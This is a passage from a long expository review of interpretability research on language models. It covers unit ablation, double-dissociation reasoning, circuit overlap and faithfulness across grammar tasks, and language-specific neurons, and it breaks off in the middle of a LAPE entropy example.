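The garbled sentences are weak evidence of damage to a language network, even if they resemble aphasia. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights of a model that names pictures, one layer at a time. They compared its mistakes, such as "moth" for "butterfly", with those of 278 people who had aphasia after a stroke. For 97.8% of the patients, some setting of the noise reproduced the frequency of at least six of the seven types of response. Confining the noise to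 the units most engaged by picture naming did not change the overall quality of the match. The researchers could choose from 4,000 settings, and their localizer was not the one based on sentences and non-words. Still, their result suggests that a model can make aphasia-like errors without targeted damage to language units.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Even a perfectly controlled ablation would not establish what the units do. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), which applies the methods of neuroscience to a simulated MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, then disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked which games still ran.

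Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors in a chip one at a time and checked whether each of three games still ran. About 1,560 of the transistors stopped all three games when disabled, about as many had no effect, and some of the rest stopped only one game. Engineers know how this chip works, and none of its transistors is specific to a game. They belong to simple circuits, such as those that add numbers, and a game fails if it needs the disabled part. A neuroscientist might still conclude from these results that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors. Better controls would not have prevented this mistake, because Jonas and Kording could disable each transistor cleanly and test every one.

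Language-selective units may be more like the transistors whose removal stopped every game. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their ablation leaves a model unable to understand its input, and so unable to do any task given in words. A model that had lost only language and a model that had lost nearly all its abilities would both fail SyntaxGym and BLiMP, so telling them apart requires an ablation that leaves some other ability intact.

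## Whether reasoning and social inference have units of their own

Suppose that ablating some units leaves a model unable to do mathematics but still able to reason about people. Neuropsychologists call this pattern, in which damage impairs one task but spares another, a *single dissociation*. It is weak evidence that the damaged part serves only the impaired task. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare it to a knee injury that lets a person walk but not run, since both use the knee but running demands more of it.

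In a *double dissociation*, damage to part A impairs task 1 and spares task 2, while damage to part B does the reverse. If task 1 failed after damage to A only because it was the harder task, it should also have failed after damage to B.

Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, gives an example from the study of memory. In the 1960s, the dominant theory held that information reaches long-term memory by way of short-term memory. This was consistent with the patient HM, who after surgery on both temporal lobes could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. But the theory could not explain KF, who after a head injury could recall only the first of two digits yet learned new material normally. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice at first called this combination "theoretically impossible". Together, the two cases shifted support to theories in which information can reach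 long-term memory without passing through the short-term store.

An apparent double dissociation can still come from a single system. Suppose that one system performs both tasks. Task 2 loses a point for every percent of damage, while task 1 holds up well at first and then collapses:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, 30% damage | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B, 80% damage | 10 | 20 |

Patient A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B does the reverse, but only because B has more damage. Shallice's solution was to require that A outperform B on one task and B outperform A on the other. Here A outperforms B on both, so these results are not evidence for two systems.

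### Double dissociations without modules

David Plaut's 1995 paper *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* raised a more serious objection. Plaut studied a small neural network that had learned to read 40 words. One set of connections mapped a word's letters to a rough version of its meaning, and a second set, running through "clean-up" units, refined it. Every word used both pathways. According to Davies, removing 20% of the first set mainly impaired abstract words, and removing 70% of the connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words.

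Brain damage can have similar effects. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes one patient who could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and another who could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. These opposite patterns need not mean that the brain has a separate module for each kind of word. Plaut's network had no such modules, but training made its clean-up pathway more useful for concrete words, because they had more semantic features and these tended to occur together.

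Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module", since the two pathways do contribute differently to the two kinds of words. The double dissociation correctly indicates this difference, but naming the pathways after the impaired tasks would misdescribe what they do. It would be the same mistake to name the transistors after the only video game that stopped working when they were disabled.

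Random damage can also produce double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports them in a network with a single mechanism and attributes them to chance, since a few of many damaged copies will do unusually badly on one task or the other. Davies describes a later experiment by Plunkett and Bandelow on a network that formed plurals and past tenses. They made 13,720 copies, each missing a random 1% of the connections. By their strictest definition, 126 copies kept the regular verbs and lost the irregular ones, and one copy did the reverse.

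Malharin and colleagues found both patterns in a simpler version of Plaut's network after randomly damaging the connections from letters to meaning. Most of the 100 damaged copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. They counted even modest differences, a looser standard than Plunkett and Bandelow's. When they damaged the connections among the semantic units, only concrete words were disproportionately impaired.

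In Bullinaria's simulations, accidental double dissociations become single dissociations as the network grows, because each connection then contributes little to any output. A network can need tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires to avoid them. Language models are far larger than these networks, but they also have outlier units with very large values, so a few units may still have disproportionately large effects.

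Davies defends the inference from double dissociation to separate systems as an inference to the best explanation, which can be reasonable without being conclusive. On this view, what matters is how probable the observed pattern would be under each theory:

P(two systems | DD) / P(one system | DD) = [P(DD | two systems) / P(DD | one system)] × [P(two systems) / P(one system)]

Davies estimates from Plunkett and Bandelow's counts that two randomly damaged copies of their single-route network would form a double dissociation about 1.3 times in a million. If a network with two routes would do so more often, observing a double dissociation is evidence for two routes, although other evidence might still favour a single route. Nick Chater is more sceptical and argues that double dissociation is not reliable as a general principle, so each case has to be judged on its merits.

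Language models avoid some difficulties of studying patients with brain damage. Neuropsychologists comparing two patients have to assume that their minds were organized alike before their injuries and that the damage did not reorganize what remained. With a language model, researchers can ablate one group of units, restore it, and then ablate another in the same model, and the weights stay fixed throughout.

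### Localizers for reasoning and theory of mind

The human brain's multiple-demand network, a set of mainly frontal and parietal regions, responds more strongly to hard problems than to easy ones, whether the problems are spatial, verbal or mathematical. The theory-of-mind network, centred on the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes and on the midline of the cortex, responds when people think about what someone believes or wants. AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted the localizers for both networks to language models.

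The reasoning test contrasted 100 hard arithmetic problems with 100 easy ones. The hard problems added or subtracted two numbers between 100 and 200 ("Solve 151 + 192?"), and the easy ones used numbers from 1 to 20. Because the hard problems also had larger numbers, the contrast could select units that respond to three-digit numbers.

The test for theory of mind used ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories from brain-imaging research. In one false-belief story, a family leaves a tied game early because they expect rain to postpone it, and the game ends 5–3 while they are on their way home. The question is whether they believe the score is 5–3 when they arrive. In a false-photograph story, the outdated information is in a picture, map or text instead of a person's mind. In one, books from the early 1900s describe a country as rich, but a plague then ruins its economy.

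Ten stories of each kind are very few for ranking over 100,000 units, though they may be enough for a brain scan. Chance would put about 1% of the units above t = 2.55, which at this sample size corresponds to a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. A unit with a real difference of half a standard deviation would have an expected t-value of about 1.1, so many units with no real difference would outrank it by chance. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the theory-of-mind units were scattered across more layers than the other units, and suggest that the small number of stories might be the reason.

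The team then set the top 1% of units to zero in ten models trained to follow instructions. They tested the reasoning units on MATH, a set of 4,914 multiple-choice questions at five levels of difficulty, and expected larger losses on harder questions. They report this pattern in three of the ten models. The changes in those models' accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
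|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −14.0 | −9.2 | −6.6 | −6.7 | −4.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | +2.8 | −7.4 | −5.3 | −3.9 | −5.5 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | −4.4 | −2.6 | −5.5 | −3.0 | −3.3 |

The drop in accuracy does not grow steadily with difficulty in any of the three models, and in Phi it is largest on the easiest questions. In all three, however, zeroing the selected units did more harm on the harder questions than zeroing random ones. Llama 2 13B had little accuracy to lose, since it averaged 29% before the ablation and guessing would give 25%.

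For theory of mind, the team used ToMi, in which someone moves an object and the model has to say where a character will look for it. The character was absent during the move in the 231 false-belief questions and saw it in the 389 true-belief questions. AlKhamissi and colleagues report specialized units in four of the ten models. The effect is clearest in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 1.1 7B, which lost 14 to 16 points on false-belief questions when the team zeroed these units, compared with 4 to 10 points when it zeroed random ones. Their scores on true-belief questions changed by less than four points.

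This looks like a single dissociation between reasoning about false beliefs and answering similar questions without them, but a bias towards naming the object's present location could also explain it. A model that always named that location would get nearly all the true-belief questions right and nearly all the false-belief questions wrong. Intact Llama 3.2 3B comes close, scoring 93% and 10%. An ablation that strengthened this bias while doing some general damage could lower the false-belief score and leave the true-belief score unchanged. When the team zeroed 2% of units in Mistral, its false-belief score fell from 79% to 40% and its true-belief score rose from 66% to 72%, as one would expect if the bias had grown stronger.

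The team tested each group of units only on its own kind of task, so the results can't show a double dissociation between reasoning and social inference.

### Language and thought

Brain damage confined to the language areas largely spares general reasoning, theory of mind and mathematics. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not reproduce this separation, because ablating the language units disables every task posed in words.

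Damage that impairs reasoning might still spare language, which would be a single dissociation. But a system in which reasoning depends on language processing would show the same asymmetry, just as the old theory of memory was consistent with HM's case but not with KF's. Evidence for a separate reasoning system would require a model that could still reason after losing its language.

Reasoning and social inference are hard to test separately from language in these models, partly because the models accept only text. An experimenter can give a person with aphasia a written sum or a set of pictures. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest extending the work to models that also take images or sound. A simpler first test, which they don't report, would be to ablate the language units and test the model on bare equations or computer code, to which those units respond less than to sentences.

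### Testing mathematical units on social tasks

In August 2025, Jamaa and colleagues tested both localizers more thoroughly, in 11 language models and five models that also accept images, with between 3 and 90 billion parameters. In each model, they zeroed the 1% of units with the highest t-values, the 1% with the lowest, or a random 1%, drawn 15 times. They evaluated the models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks and three benchmarks of mathematical or visual reasoning.

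Zeroing the selected units did not hurt performance significantly more than the controls did across these benchmarks. On MATH, zeroing the units with the lowest t-values hurt performance significantly more than zeroing either the selected units or random ones.

A unit's t-value is negative if it responds more to the comparison condition, so the units with the lowest t-values are those that most strongly prefer easy sums or false-photograph stories. The team's description of these units as the least active is therefore misleading. It isn't very surprising that a model needs units sensitive to easy sums to do mathematics. The random units are a more neutral control, and disabling the selected units did not clearly do more harm than disabling random ones either.

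Jamaa and colleagues also found that zeroing the units from the arithmetic localizer lowered accuracy on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than zeroing those from the theory-of-mind localizer did. One would expect the opposite if the theory-of-mind localizer had found the units that matter most for social inference.

One possible explanation is that social inference depends on general reasoning, and that the arithmetic localizer found units for it. Another is that this localizer happened to select more units that the model needs for all tasks. The scoring method might also have contributed. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers, but Jamaa and colleagues had the model produce the letter of its choice, so an ablation that disrupted only this step would look like a loss of reasoning. Jamaa and colleagues did not report how ablating the theory-of-mind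 units affected mathematics, which might have helped to distinguish these explanations.

### Theory of mind and pragmatics

*On Emergent Social World Models*, a study from February 2026, investigates whether models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the understanding of what speakers mean beyond their literal words. Recognizing irony, for example, seems to require some idea of the speaker's beliefs. The study contrasts *functional specialization*, in which the two abilities use different mechanisms, with *functional integration*, in which they share a substantial part of their mechanisms.

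They first compared the accuracy of 48 models on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other (r = 0.68). Larger models are usually better at both, which could explain the correlation, so the researchers controlled for size and training type. Theory-of-mind accuracy still predicted pragmatic accuracy better than scores on two language benchmarks did. But scores on one of those benchmarks, BLiMP, may vary too little to predict much. The ten intact models in AlKhamissi and colleagues' experiment all scored between 80% and 86% on it.

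The researchers then built much larger localizers, with 1,400 texts generated by GPT-5 from the materials of earlier brain-imaging studies. One uses the same stories in both conditions. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, a glitch changes the offer to one euro, and Ben angrily rejects it. The theory-of-mind question asks what Ben believes about the offer, while the control question asks how much money he now has. The story's subject matter and vocabulary therefore cannot explain why a unit responds more strongly to one condition.

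In 20 models, they zeroed up to 1% of units, choosing those whose responses differed most between the two conditions in either direction. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of units that responded almost identically to both. This control really is neutral about the contrast, unlike the units with the lowest t-values in the 2025 study. Averaged over all models and localizers, the results for the six predictions were:

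| Prediction | Estimate (95% interval) | Held? |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating theory-of-mind units lowers theory-of-mind accuracy | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | Yes |
| It does so more than the control ablation | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | Yes |
| Ablating theory-of-mind units lowers pragmatic accuracy | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | Yes |
| It does so more than the control ablation | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | Yes |
| It does not lower accuracy on the language benchmarks | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | Yes |
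| It harms pragmatics more than the language benchmarks | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) | No |

The researchers speak of functional integration because units chosen for theory of mind mattered about as much for pragmatics as for theory of mind. They call the evidence "suggestive", which seems right. In both cases, roughly three-quarters of the loss also occurred when they zeroed units that did not respond to the contrast. If the estimates are in log-odds, as is usual for this kind of regression, the additional loss of 0.06 is a little over one percentage point for a model that scores 70%.

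The finding of "no decline" in language is also uncertain, because the study used only two language benchmarks and the interval is wide enough to include a loss as large as the one on pragmatics. The failure of the sixth prediction reflects the same uncertainty. The study therefore does not yet show that a model can lose social inference and keep its language.

The localizers based on latent beliefs and economic games drove the overall result, while the one based on irony and deception, which should be closest to pragmatics, did no more harm than its control. In 13 of the models, the researchers also tested entity tracking, which requires remembering what is in each of several boxes. Ablating the units found by most localizers, including those that drove the overall result, harmed this task the most. False-belief stories often require keeping track of an object too, so the shared mechanism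 may partly be one for remembering where things are.

When two abilities fail together, they may share a mechanism, or their mechanisms may just be close to each other. A stroke can destroy two neighbouring brain regions at once. Likewise, zeroing a unit can disrupt two features that both use it, even if the model computes them separately.

### What a clean double dissociation would look like

A clean test would use a single model that performs both tasks well, and ablate two groups of units in turn. Let M be the units selected for mathematics, S the units selected for social inference, and D(M, social) the drop in social accuracy after ablating M. The crossover that Shallice required is then

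D(M, maths) > D(S, maths) and D(S, social) > D(M, social)

AlKhamissi and colleagues measured only D(M, maths) and D(S, social), which never appear in the same inequality. Jamaa and colleagues tested the second inequality and found the reverse.

Both inequalities could hold even if each ablation badly damaged both abilities, so a clean result also requires the other task to survive. Invented scores for such a result might look like this:

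| Units ablated | Mathematics | Characters' beliefs | Facts of the same stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| Selected for mathematics | 50 | 78 | 84 |
| Selected for social inference | 79 | 52 | 83 |
| Matched controls | 79 | 79 | 84 |

The last column tests whether the model can still read a story and keep track of where things are. Without it, a drop in the third column might reflect damage to entity tracking or to language in general. As with the language units, activation patching would be better than zeroing, and controls matched for layer and magnitude would be better than random draws. All three tasks should use the same answer format.

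The pattern should also hold when researchers ablate more or fewer units, since a crossover at only one size might be an accident of where the two damage curves lie. It should recur with new localizer texts, other benchmarks and other models, with the percentage of units fixed in advance. Otherwise, researchers who try enough combinations will eventually find a double dissociation by chance.

A result like this would show that mathematics and social inference depend on the two groups of units to very different degrees, but not that either group handles its task without the other units. Features spread over shared units can produce the same crossover, and Plaut's network produced a crossover even though both of its pathways contributed to every word.

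## Whether grammar tasks share one mechanism

If a dense model has a language processor, different grammatical tasks should use the same parts of it. The human language network seems to work this way, since the whole network is sensitive to both grammar and vocabulary. To test this in a model, researchers have to find the parts each task relies on and compare them.

### Formal and functional competence

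Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish *formal competence*, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from *functional competence*, which is the ability to understand language and use it in the world. Hanna and colleagues summarize formal competence as covering sounds, word forms, syntax and word meanings, and functional competence as covering reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. For example, continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" takes formal competence, while working out who has the keys at the end of a story takes functional competence.

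Mahowald and colleagues judged language models surprisingly good at formal competence but uneven at functional competence, though models' reasoning has improved markedly since. These two kinds of competence rely on different mechanisms in the human brain, and they suggest that models might do better with a similar separation. Designers could build in this separation, or it could emerge during training.

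*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) found that OLMo 2, an open model, learned grammar earlier in training than false-belief tasks. Within 25 billion tokens, the model scored above 80% on BLiMP, the benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, but it needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on false-belief tasks. This delay doesn't show that the model has separate mechanisms for grammar and false beliefs, because a single mechanism could also learn easy tasks before hard ones.

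### How to find a circuit

Hanna and colleagues looked for the separation by comparing circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that can perform a task on its own. They treated each attention head and each whole feed-forward layer as one component. Every component reads the residual stream, so it has a connection from every component in earlier blocks. A model with 32 blocks of 32 heads has more than half a million such connections.

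Like activation patching, the method needs pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature the task tests, such as the clean input "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet". The score *m* is the probability the model gives to plural verbs minus the probability it gives to singular ones. For example, *m* might be 0.60 on the clean input. On the corrupted input, the model gives singular verbs the higher probability, so the score, now called *m*₀, might be −0.60.

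To test a candidate circuit, one runs the model on the clean sentence but gives every connection outside the circuit the value it had on the corrupted sentence. (These values come from real text, so the test escapes Hanna and colleagues' objection to setting units to zero.) If the score is now *m*_C, the circuit's *faithfulness* is

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

For example, if *m*_C = 0.42, then F = (0.42 + 0.60) / (0.60 + 0.60) = 0.85, so the circuit preserves 85% of the difference between the two sentences. F can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out connections that make the right answer less likely.

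The remaining problem is choosing the connections. One could corrupt each in turn and see how much *m* changes, but that would take a separate run for every connection. Hanna and colleagues estimate the change instead:

effect ≈ (z′ − z) · g

Here z and z′ are the sending component's outputs on the clean and corrupted sentences. The gradient g is the rate at which *m* changes with each coordinate of the receiving component's input. If the corrupted sentence lowers one coordinate by 2 and leaves the others unchanged, and *m* rises by 0.1 for each unit increase in that coordinate, the estimated effect is −0.2.

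A gradient describes only small changes, though. If the model is very confident about the clean sentence, *m* may barely change under a small disturbance but fall sharply under a large one. The method therefore averages the gradient over several points between the clean input and the corrupted one. Hanna and colleagues then ranked the connections by the size of their effect, whether helpful or harmful, and kept the fewest top-ranked connections needed to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

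### How much the circuits overlap

They applied this procedure to five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, with 500 examples per task. None of the models had received training to follow instructions. The tasks were:

| Competence | Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Subject-verb agreement | Match the verb to a singular or plural subject |
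| Formal | Gendered pronouns | Choose "he" for a hero and "she" for a heroine |
| Formal | Negative polarity items | Use words like "ever" only where something like "no" permits them |
| Formal | Hypernymy | Name the category that roses belong to |
| Formal | Wug test | Give the singular or plural of an invented noun |
| Functional | Indirect object identification | Work out which of two people receives something |
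| Functional | Entity tracking | Recall which object is in which box |
| Functional | Coloured objects | Recall the colour of one of several objects |
| Functional | Greater-than | Choose an end year for a war that began in a given year |
| Functional | Countries and capitals | Name a country's capital (or, in a variant, the reverse) |

The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections in both, divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 10,000 connections each that share 2,000 have an overlap of 2,000 / 18,000 = 0.11.

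Overlap between tasks was typically low, with a median of 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal and a functional one. These figures are above chance, since two random circuits that each held 2% of the connections would overlap by about 0.01. But if the formal tasks shared a single grammar system, their overlap should be far higher than 0.15 and more clearly above the overlap between other tasks. The measure can detect sharing where it exists. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country overlapped by 0.43, and the three tasks about people, boxes and coloured objects averaged 0.27.

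Some of the overlap figures are low partly because the circuits differ in size. The agreement circuit contains 0.71% of a model's connections on average and the coloured-objects circuit 3.00%, so even if the larger contained all of the smaller, their overlap would be only 0.24. Hanna and colleagues therefore also calculated how much of each circuit the others contained. The functional circuits did not contain the formal ones as a whole, even though the functional tasks also come in sentences. The circuits for two tasks without sentences, simple sums and repeating a random token, still overlapped with the formal circuits by 0.09 on average.

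Every feed-forward layer appears in every circuit, and nearly all the connections common to all circuits run from one feed-forward layer to another. These connections span the whole depth of the model, so they aren't just an early stage that prepares words for later processing. Hanna and colleagues call this shared structure an "MLP backbone". Excluding it shrank the circuits by at least half but only lowered the median overlap between circuits from 0.11 to 0.10. The researchers presumably removed more than the connections common to every circuit, because if those made up half of each circuit, any two circuits would overlap by at least 0.33.

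The backbone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The analysis counts each feed-forward layer as a single component, although a layer may have over 10,000 neurons, so two tasks can both need the same layer but use different neurons in it. Overlap was also low in a finer version of the analysis that used individual coordinates of what each component writes to the residual stream.

However, the contrast with the brain may be smaller than it looks. A voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two grammatical tasks could activate the same voxels through largely different cells. Brain imaging would then show a single network even though a circuit analysis would show many.

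### Whether one task's circuit can perform another

Hanna and colleagues' second comparison, *cross-task faithfulness*, tests whether a circuit found for one task can do another. Testing the pronoun circuit on agreement, for example, means running the model on "The keys on the cabinet", keeping only the connections in the pronoun circuit, and giving all the others the values they have on "The key on the cabinet". F then measures how much of the model's preference for "are" remains.

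The median was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional tasks. Between a formal task and a functional task, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When the researchers grouped the tasks by which circuits performed them best, all five formal tasks formed one group, separate from the functional tasks. The separation became clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole components, and again with single coordinates.

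The two measures disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, while faithfulness depends on what the connections do. Suppose two circuits of 4,000 connections each share 400. Their overlap is 400 / 7,600 = 0.05, but if those 400 carry most of the effect in both tasks, each circuit may perform the other's task fairly well. If the circuits instead share 3,600 connections, their overlap is 0.82, but faithfulness may be zero if the missing 400 include the only route by which the subject's number reaches the verb.

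Hanna and colleagues see the overlap measure as closer to brain imaging, which shows whether two tasks use the same places. They argue that cross-task faithfulness is just as valid because it accounts for how much each place matters. But cross-task faithfulness has its own distortions. A circuit may score well on another task partly because it omits connections that hinder that task, and some of the largest circuits, such as the one for hypernymy, were among the best at performing other tasks.

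If the model had a single language processor, both measures should be high. A median of 0.11 means that one formal task's circuit typically recovers about a ninth of the model's preference on another formal task, while that task's own circuit recovers at least 85%. The results fit better with each grammatical task having mostly its own connections but sharing a few important ones with the others.

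### Lopsided transfer

A newer study lets one check individual pairs of tasks. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, took the 2.5% of connections with the largest effects for each of ten tasks in five models. Three of the tasks resemble Hanna and colleagues' formal ones. In three of the models, these circuits had the following faithfulness on one another's tasks:

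| Circuit found for | Tested on | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Pronouns | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Pronouns | Agreement | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Agreement | Hypernyms | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Hypernyms | Agreement | 0.56 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Pronouns | Hypernyms | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Hypernyms | Pronouns | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Some of these values are much higher than 0.11, perhaps in part because the circuits are larger. But they depend on which task's circuit is tested on the other task. In Llama, the pronoun circuit can nearly do agreement, while the agreement circuit does only half of the pronoun task. The asymmetry is reversed in Qwen, so the Llama result doesn't show that agreement generally uses a subset of the connections needed for pronouns. If one system did both tasks, each circuit should work on the other task in every model.

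Kisako and colleagues focused mainly on arithmetic. In Qwen3 8B, the circuit for sums written in digits had a faithfulness of 0.53 on sums written in words, close to the 0.57 of that task's own circuit, so it does not depend on how the sum is written. It scored −0.01 on agreement. They conclude that language and arithmetic have largely separate circuits. The separation is less complete in the other direction, since the agreement circuit scored 0.24 on sums in digits, where the arithmetic circuit itself scored only 0.60.

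One of their results fits poorly with any division of circuits by subject. They also gave models a grammar task, which was to find the head word of the smallest phrase in a three-word sentence. In Qwen3 8B, the circuits for agreement, pronouns and hypernyms scored between −0.06 and 0.03 on this task, while a circuit for spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" in words scored 0.45. Naming the head word and spelling out the expression both involve finding the right item in the prompt and writing it down, and the circuits may reflect that operation more than grammar or arithmetic. This would be like the microprocessor, where the transistors belonged to simple operations that several games used.

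### Units for grammatical agreement

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* studies units instead of connections. To check that their localizer gives consistent results, the researchers ran it separately on two halves of the sentence pairs for each of BLiMP's 67 grammatical patterns. Averaged over seven models, 63% to 95% of the units selected on one half were also selected on the other, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

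These units therefore respond reliably, but their reliability is weak evidence of how much a model needs them. Although zeroing them did more harm than zeroing random units, the harm was not significantly greater for patterns with more consistent units.

The researchers then compared the selections for different patterns. No unit in any model belonged to all 67, though one in Gemma belonged to 52. Most of the categories into which linguists sort the patterns had little reality in the models. Two patterns involving quantifiers, for example, shared only 2% of their units on average, slightly less than they shared with patterns from other categories. Agreement was the exception:

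| Kind of agreement | Units shared within the same kind | With other kinds of agreement | With other grammatical patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these books") | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb ("the books are") | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Pronoun and antecedent ("the girl saw herself") | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

Each kind of agreement shares about three times as many units with the other kinds as with the rest of grammar. This could reflect a common mechanism for matching one word's form to another's, or a general reaction to a word that doesn't fit. To test the second explanation, the researchers replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which kept the sentences grammatical but made their meaning odd. The units selected for this contrast overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%.

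The study takes the 13.3% overlap as evidence that the agreement units mainly capture syntax, because it is lower than the overlap among kinds of agreement. But it is only slightly below the 15.3% for pronouns and well above the overlap between agreement and other grammatical patterns. Agreement units seem to share more with units that react to odd word choices than with units for the rest of grammar. At least part of what the kinds of agreement share may therefore be a response to unexpected words.

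The researchers found a similar pattern across languages in one model, Gemma. Russian and English shared 10% of their agreement units, and Chinese and English shared 2%. In a comparison of subject-verb agreement across 57 languages, syntactically similar languages tended to share more units (a rank correlation of 0.46). Czech and Serbo-Croatian shared 72%, the most of any pair in a wider set of 90 languages, while Tamil and Breton shared none.

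### Whether the two studies conflict

According to Hanna and colleagues, formal tasks have little in common, while the agreement study's title says that different types of agreement recruit the *same* units. Part of the contrast comes from the scales. The agreement study reports the share *o* of each selection that also appears in the other. Since both selections have the same size *n*, they have *on* units in common and 2*n* − *on* units in total, which gives

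overlap = o / (2 − o)

Different kinds of agreement share 15% to 23% of units, which is an overlap of 0.08 to 0.13 on Hanna and colleagues' scale. The median overlap for Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks was 0.15. The study that reported "the same units" for different kinds of agreement therefore found no more sharing than Hanna and colleagues, who reported little overlap. The two studies judged sharing against different baselines. The first compared agreement with the rest of grammar, where sharing is even rarer, while Hanna and colleagues compared formal tasks with the unified network that neuroscientists describe in the brain.

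The numbers are not strictly comparable, because two tasks can share units without sharing connections, and vice versa. Suppose one attention head detects a plural subject, another detects a plural determiner, and both respond by raising coordinate 700 of the residual stream. The two tasks then share a unit but not the connections that lead to it. Conversely, a single connection between two feed-forward layers carries thousands of coordinates, so two tasks can share that connection while depending on different units, such as coordinates 700 and 1,200.

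The selection methods also differ. Connections are selected for a circuit by their estimated effect on the answer, whereas the localizer selects units whose activity differs between two sets of sentences. Units selected by activity may have little effect on performance. In DeepSeek, zeroing them did almost no harm. The agreement study also did not test whether ablating the units for one kind of agreement harms another kind, which would be the counterpart of cross-task faithfulness. Its evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore mostly that the same units respond to different kinds of agreement.

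Despite these differences, both studies reject a general grammar system. The agreement study concludes that models lack units that support syntax in general, and Hanna and colleagues found no single formal network. Baars allowed a language processor to contain smaller processors, so the many separate grammatical mechanisms could still belong to one. But something would have to link them, and the best candidate so far is the few important connections suggested by cross-task faithfulness.

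### Shared attention heads

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found a few components that are important for several constructions. They studied filler-gap dependencies, as in "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" is the object of "liked" although it comes earlier. If "who" is changed to "that", the sentence needs another object after the verb. They used activation patching to swap the activity of individual attention heads and feed-forward layers between such pairs of sentences in seven constructions.

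In Pythia 1B, a small open model, the same few attention heads in the middle layers carried information from the filler to the verb in all seven constructions. Larger models showed the same kind of sharing. Embedded questions are about 15 times as frequent as one of the other constructions ("Who the dancer is listening to is…"), and the model learned to process them earlier in training, but it ended up using the same mechanism for both. The eight contexts tested for negative polarity items did not share a mechanism in this way.

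The localizer would hardly have revealed this. In the agreement study, filler-gap patterns shared only 13% of their units with one another, compared with 5% with other patterns. Selecting the most responsive units can miss a mechanism that mainly moves information from one word to another.

Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the activity of three of the heads by up to 1.5 and tested Pythia 1B on BLiMP. Its judgments of filler-gap sentences generally improved, or stayed the same where they were already near the ceiling. It also got better at negative polarity items, quantifiers, and subject-verb agreement with other nouns in between. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads are used for grammatical dependencies in general. The pattern of important components was different when the model recalled which country a capital belongs to, so the heads don't seem to be used for every kind of retrieval.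 Tasks such as entity tracking, which also require the model to connect distant words, would be a harder test of whether the heads' function is specifically grammatical.

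## Neurons specific to one human language

Most of the evidence about grammar in dense models comes from English, but these models also write in many other languages. They might use some neurons for French and others for Chinese, for example. A *language-specific neuron* is active mainly for text in one or a few human languages. These neurons are in the feed-forward layers, whereas the language localizer selects units of the residual stream.

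### The entropy score

The usual method for finding these neurons comes from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They gave models 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of six or seven languages and recorded how often each neuron was active, meaning that its activation was above zero. If pₖ is the share of tokens in language k for which a neuron is active, the method first divides each rate by the sum of the rates over all n languages:

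qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

It then takes the entropy of the results, called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE:

LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + qₙ ln qₙ)

The score is low if one language accounts for most of a neuron's activity, and highest if every language has the same rate. Suppose a neuron is active for 40% of French tokens, 2% of Spanish, 2% of English and 1% of Chinese. The rates add up to 0.45, so the shares are 0.889, 0.044, 0.044 and 0.022, and

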